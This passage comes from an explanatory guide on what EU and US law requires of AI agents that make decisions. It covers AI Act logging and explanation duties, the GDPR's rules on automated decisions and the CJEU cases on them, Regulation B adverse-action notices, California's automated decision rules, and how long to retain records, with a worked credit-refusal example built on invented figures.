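Some Annex III systems can avoid the high-risk label because they do only a narrow procedural task, such as translating an application. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal traits, such as by predicting someone's reliability. The seller's agent may profile prospects too, but profiling doesn't make a use high-risk if Annex III doesn't list that use.

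The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) are not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission scheduled the final version for the end of 2026, so a firm with a borderline case should check for that version before relying on an example from the draft.

### What the AI Act requires firms to log

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that buys a credit agent is a deployer, while one that builds an agent and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

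| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider, through the design | Let overseers understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people that the system is used on them |
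| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to the person affected, on request |

Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same dates.

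Systems already in use on those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Agents change often, and the regulation doesn't settle whether a new language model or a rewritten prompt counts as a significant change. A lender that relies on the exemption will need the version numbers in its journal to show what changed and when.

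Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logs must help to identify risks and major modifications, and must support monitoring by both provider and deployer. The article prescribes specific fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It does not require a rationale or a confidence score. Zhao and colleagues note that it also leaves open which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

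Two groups read more into Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. FINOS considers its Tier 3 sufficient for Article 12 and its Tiers 0 and 1 insufficient. Tier 0 keeps hardly anything, so that objection is easy to accept. But Tier 1 records inputs, tool calls and outcomes, and the article calls for recording events. A lender has good practical grounds for logging human reviews and reasons as well, but it shouldn't assume that the wording of Article 12 requires this.

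Firms must keep logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, according to both activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Banks and other regulated financial firms keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. A deployer that finds a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities, but it is unlikely to find one if nobody reads the logs.

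### Who can ask for an explanation under the AI Act

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for an explanation if three things are true:

- the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III
- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them about as significantly
- the person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

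The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation has to be good enough for a consumer to challenge the decision.

It is unclear when anyone can first use this right. The 2026 regulation postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. Winning that argument would gain the lender little for fully automated decisions, because data protection law already grants the same right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already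 grant that right, so it will matter most when a person makes the final decision using an AI system's output.

### What the GDPR adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It applies to refunds and marketing emails as well as loans. The 2026 changes to the AI Act leave the GDPR intact.

Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may make them only if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people access to their data and, for these automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

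Article 22 can still apply when a second firm is involved in the process. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on the score when it decides on a contract.

The Court explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on.

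An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to disclose her data, the formula, and the value she received for each factor, along with other people's scores from the six months before and after hers so that the answer could be checked. The CJEU instead held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard by itself. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

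An operator who answers such a request with the agent's full trace, or with a fluent rationale that doesn't match the real procedure, would therefore fail to comply.

The Court also ruled that a firm that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. Austria could not keep a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

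Refusing a $240 refund probably doesn't have a "similarly significant" effect in most cases, but a firm can't rely on the amount alone, because the Austrian case began with a contract worth €10 a month. The ordinary right of access applies either way. The Court noted that this right extends to data a firm generates about someone, such as a credit profile, so a customer can probably obtain the reason and confidence recorded in her journal entry. The seller should write entries assuming that the customer will read them.

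### What American lenders must explain

Long before American lenders used AI agents, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act required them to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must either include the specific principal reasons in the notice or explain there how the applicant can obtain them.

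Under Regulation B, a lender can't explain a decision by saying only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant. If it used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further details, including the score and the agency that supplied the report.

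These duties apply to every creditor, whether a clerk or an agent makes the decision. Regulation B also covers business credit, with somewhat different notice rules, so American law can cover a refusal to lend to a small company even though the EU does not class the equivalent decision as high-risk.

California's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decision-making technology. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They exclude advertising and do not list ordinary refunds.

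A covered business must tell people about the technology before using it on them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. On request, it must explain the logic that produced the output about that person and how the business used the output to decide. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so the rules still apply to an agent whose supervisor approves everything without reading it.

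California's privacy law also exempts personal information that a financial institution collects under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including most of the information in a consumer loan application. Many consumer loans therefore fall outside the new rules, so the rules will affect employers and landlords more than banks.

### One credit refusal under each set of rules

The software seller doesn't lend money, so this test uses a fictional online lender with customers in the EU and the United States. Its agent collects an applicant's credit data, runs a scorecard and refuses anyone who scores below 600. All the figures are invented.

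| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry | L-0874, 6 October, 14:20 |
| Versions | Agent 2.1; scorecard 9; lending policy 4 |
| Request | Personal loan of $3,000 |
| Evidence | Two late payments in 12 months; card balances at 91% of their limits; debt payments at 43% of income |
| Score | 550; minimum 600 |
| Decision | Refuse |
| Rationale | "Existing debt payments are too high for this applicant's income." |
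| Confidence | 0.94 |
| Human review | None |

The rationale is specific, and the evidence supports it. But the scorecard starts at 700 points and subtracts 25 for each late payment, 60 for card balances above 75% of their limits, and 40 for debt payments above 40% of income:

700 − (2 × 25) − 60 − 40 = 550

Changing one factor at a time shows which ones could have reversed the refusal:

| Change | New score | Decision |
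|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 600 | Approve |
| Card balances below 75% | 610 | Approve |
| Debt payments below 40% of income | 590 | Refuse |

The agent named the only factor that would not have changed the result. An applicant who paid off a car loan because of this explanation and reapplied would be refused again.

| Rules | What the entry provides | Is the rationale enough? |
|---|---|---|
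| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 (from December 2027) | Time, versions, evidence and score | The rules don't require one |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The score and the absence of human review | No. It omits the agent's role and the two most important factors |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The data used and the score | No. It doesn't explain the procedure actually applied |
| Regulation B | Three possible reasons in the evidence field | No. It omits two of the principal reasons |
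| California's rules, if they applied | The output about this person | No. It omits how the scorecard used her data |

A rationale such as "Overall profile suggests elevated risk" would be too vague under any of the explanation rules. "Score of 550, below the minimum of 600" is true and identifies the rule that decided the case, but Regulation B specifically excludes it as a sufficient reason.

The lender can generate a better explanation from the scorecard than from the agent's sentence. For an American applicant, software could list high card balances, late payments and high debt payments, in that order. A European applicant needs more than this list, because it doesn't show how the lender used her data. The lender could write: "We calculated a score from your late payments, card balances and debt payments. You scored 550 and needed 600. With card balances below 75% of their limits, you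 would have scored 610."

This works because a fixed scorecard makes the decision. If a language model made it, the lender would have no points to subtract and could only infer the reasons by rerunning the model. Regulation B and the CJEU both require lenders to explain the factors or procedure they actually used, so a lender that can't identify them should not let the model refuse applications.

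### Keeping too much and keeping too little

The rules on retention pull in different directions:

| Rules | Records | How long |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months, once the duties apply |
| Regulation B | Consumer credit applications, the information used, and the notice of refusal | 25 months after the notice |
| California's civil rights rules on employment | Data from automated hiring decisions | Four years |
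| GDPR | Personal data in any entry | No longer than the purpose requires |

Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, a firm may collect only the personal data it needs. People can also ask it to erase their data. The firm can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or to meet a duty under EU or member-state law, but an American retention rule is not such a duty. A lender with American and French applicants therefore can't use Regulation B's 25-month retention rule to justify keeping a French applicant's file, and needs a separate schedule for each group.

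The main argument for short retention is that nobody can steal, leak or misuse an entry that no longer exists. At 10,000 entries a month, the seller would hold 60,000 entries if it deleted them after six months and 250,000 if it deleted them after 25 months. The more entries the firm keeps, the more it may have to search when a customer asks for her data, or hand over in a lawsuit. A journal can be especially damaging in court if it shows that a reviewer spotted an error and the firm kept making it.

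Firms that delete entries early lose evidence that could help them. A customer may complain a year after a refusal, and without the entry the firm can't show which policy applied or who approved the decision. Comparing this December's refunds with last December's requires more than 12 months of data. Bias against a small group may become visible only after years of decisions, and a regulator is unlikely to look favorably on a firm that has deleted the evidence for or against it.

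A sensible compromise is to keep different parts of an entry for different periods. The seller could adopt this schedule for refunds and outreach:

| Part | Kept for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's original message | 6 months | Enough to establish most outcomes and settle most complaints |
| Entry, under an internal customer number | 2 years | Later complaints and year-on-year comparisons |
| Monthly totals by reason code and version | No limit | They identify nobody, provided the groups are not tiny |
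| List of people who opted out | As long as the firm sends marketing | The firm needs it to avoid emailing them again |

The periods are examples, and the seller would have to justify its own. Replacing names with customer numbers reduces the harm from a leak, but the entries are still personal data for as long as the seller can link the numbers to people. The last row covers people who have opted out. If the seller erases every trace of someone who opted out, the agent may find her address on a purchased list and write to her again, so the seller should keep what it needs to recognise the address and nothing else.

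A firm that reasonably expects a lawsuit in an American federal court must preserve the relevant evidence, so it has to stop deleting the journal entries involved. A judge can penalise it for losing electronic records. Deleting old refund entries on a fixed date is routine, but deleting one customer's entry the week after her lawyer writes looks like concealment. The operator therefore needs a way to exempt particular entries from the deletion schedule without suspending it for everyone.

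The operator can erase a customer's message from the journal without breaking the hash chain, but also has to delete copies in test systems and traces. Otherwise the firm will tell the customer that it has erased her message while a replay test still contains it. For access requests, the operator should be able to export everything about one customer with other people's details removed.

To test its agent for bias, a firm may need data about people's health or ethnicity. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council added in 2026, allows firms to use such data in exceptional cases, for high-risk and other systems. The firm must show that the test is strictly necessary and that synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It may not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.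 A seller that wants to compare refunds by customers' ethnicity should therefore run a limited test with a fixed end date, and keep ethnicity out of the journal.
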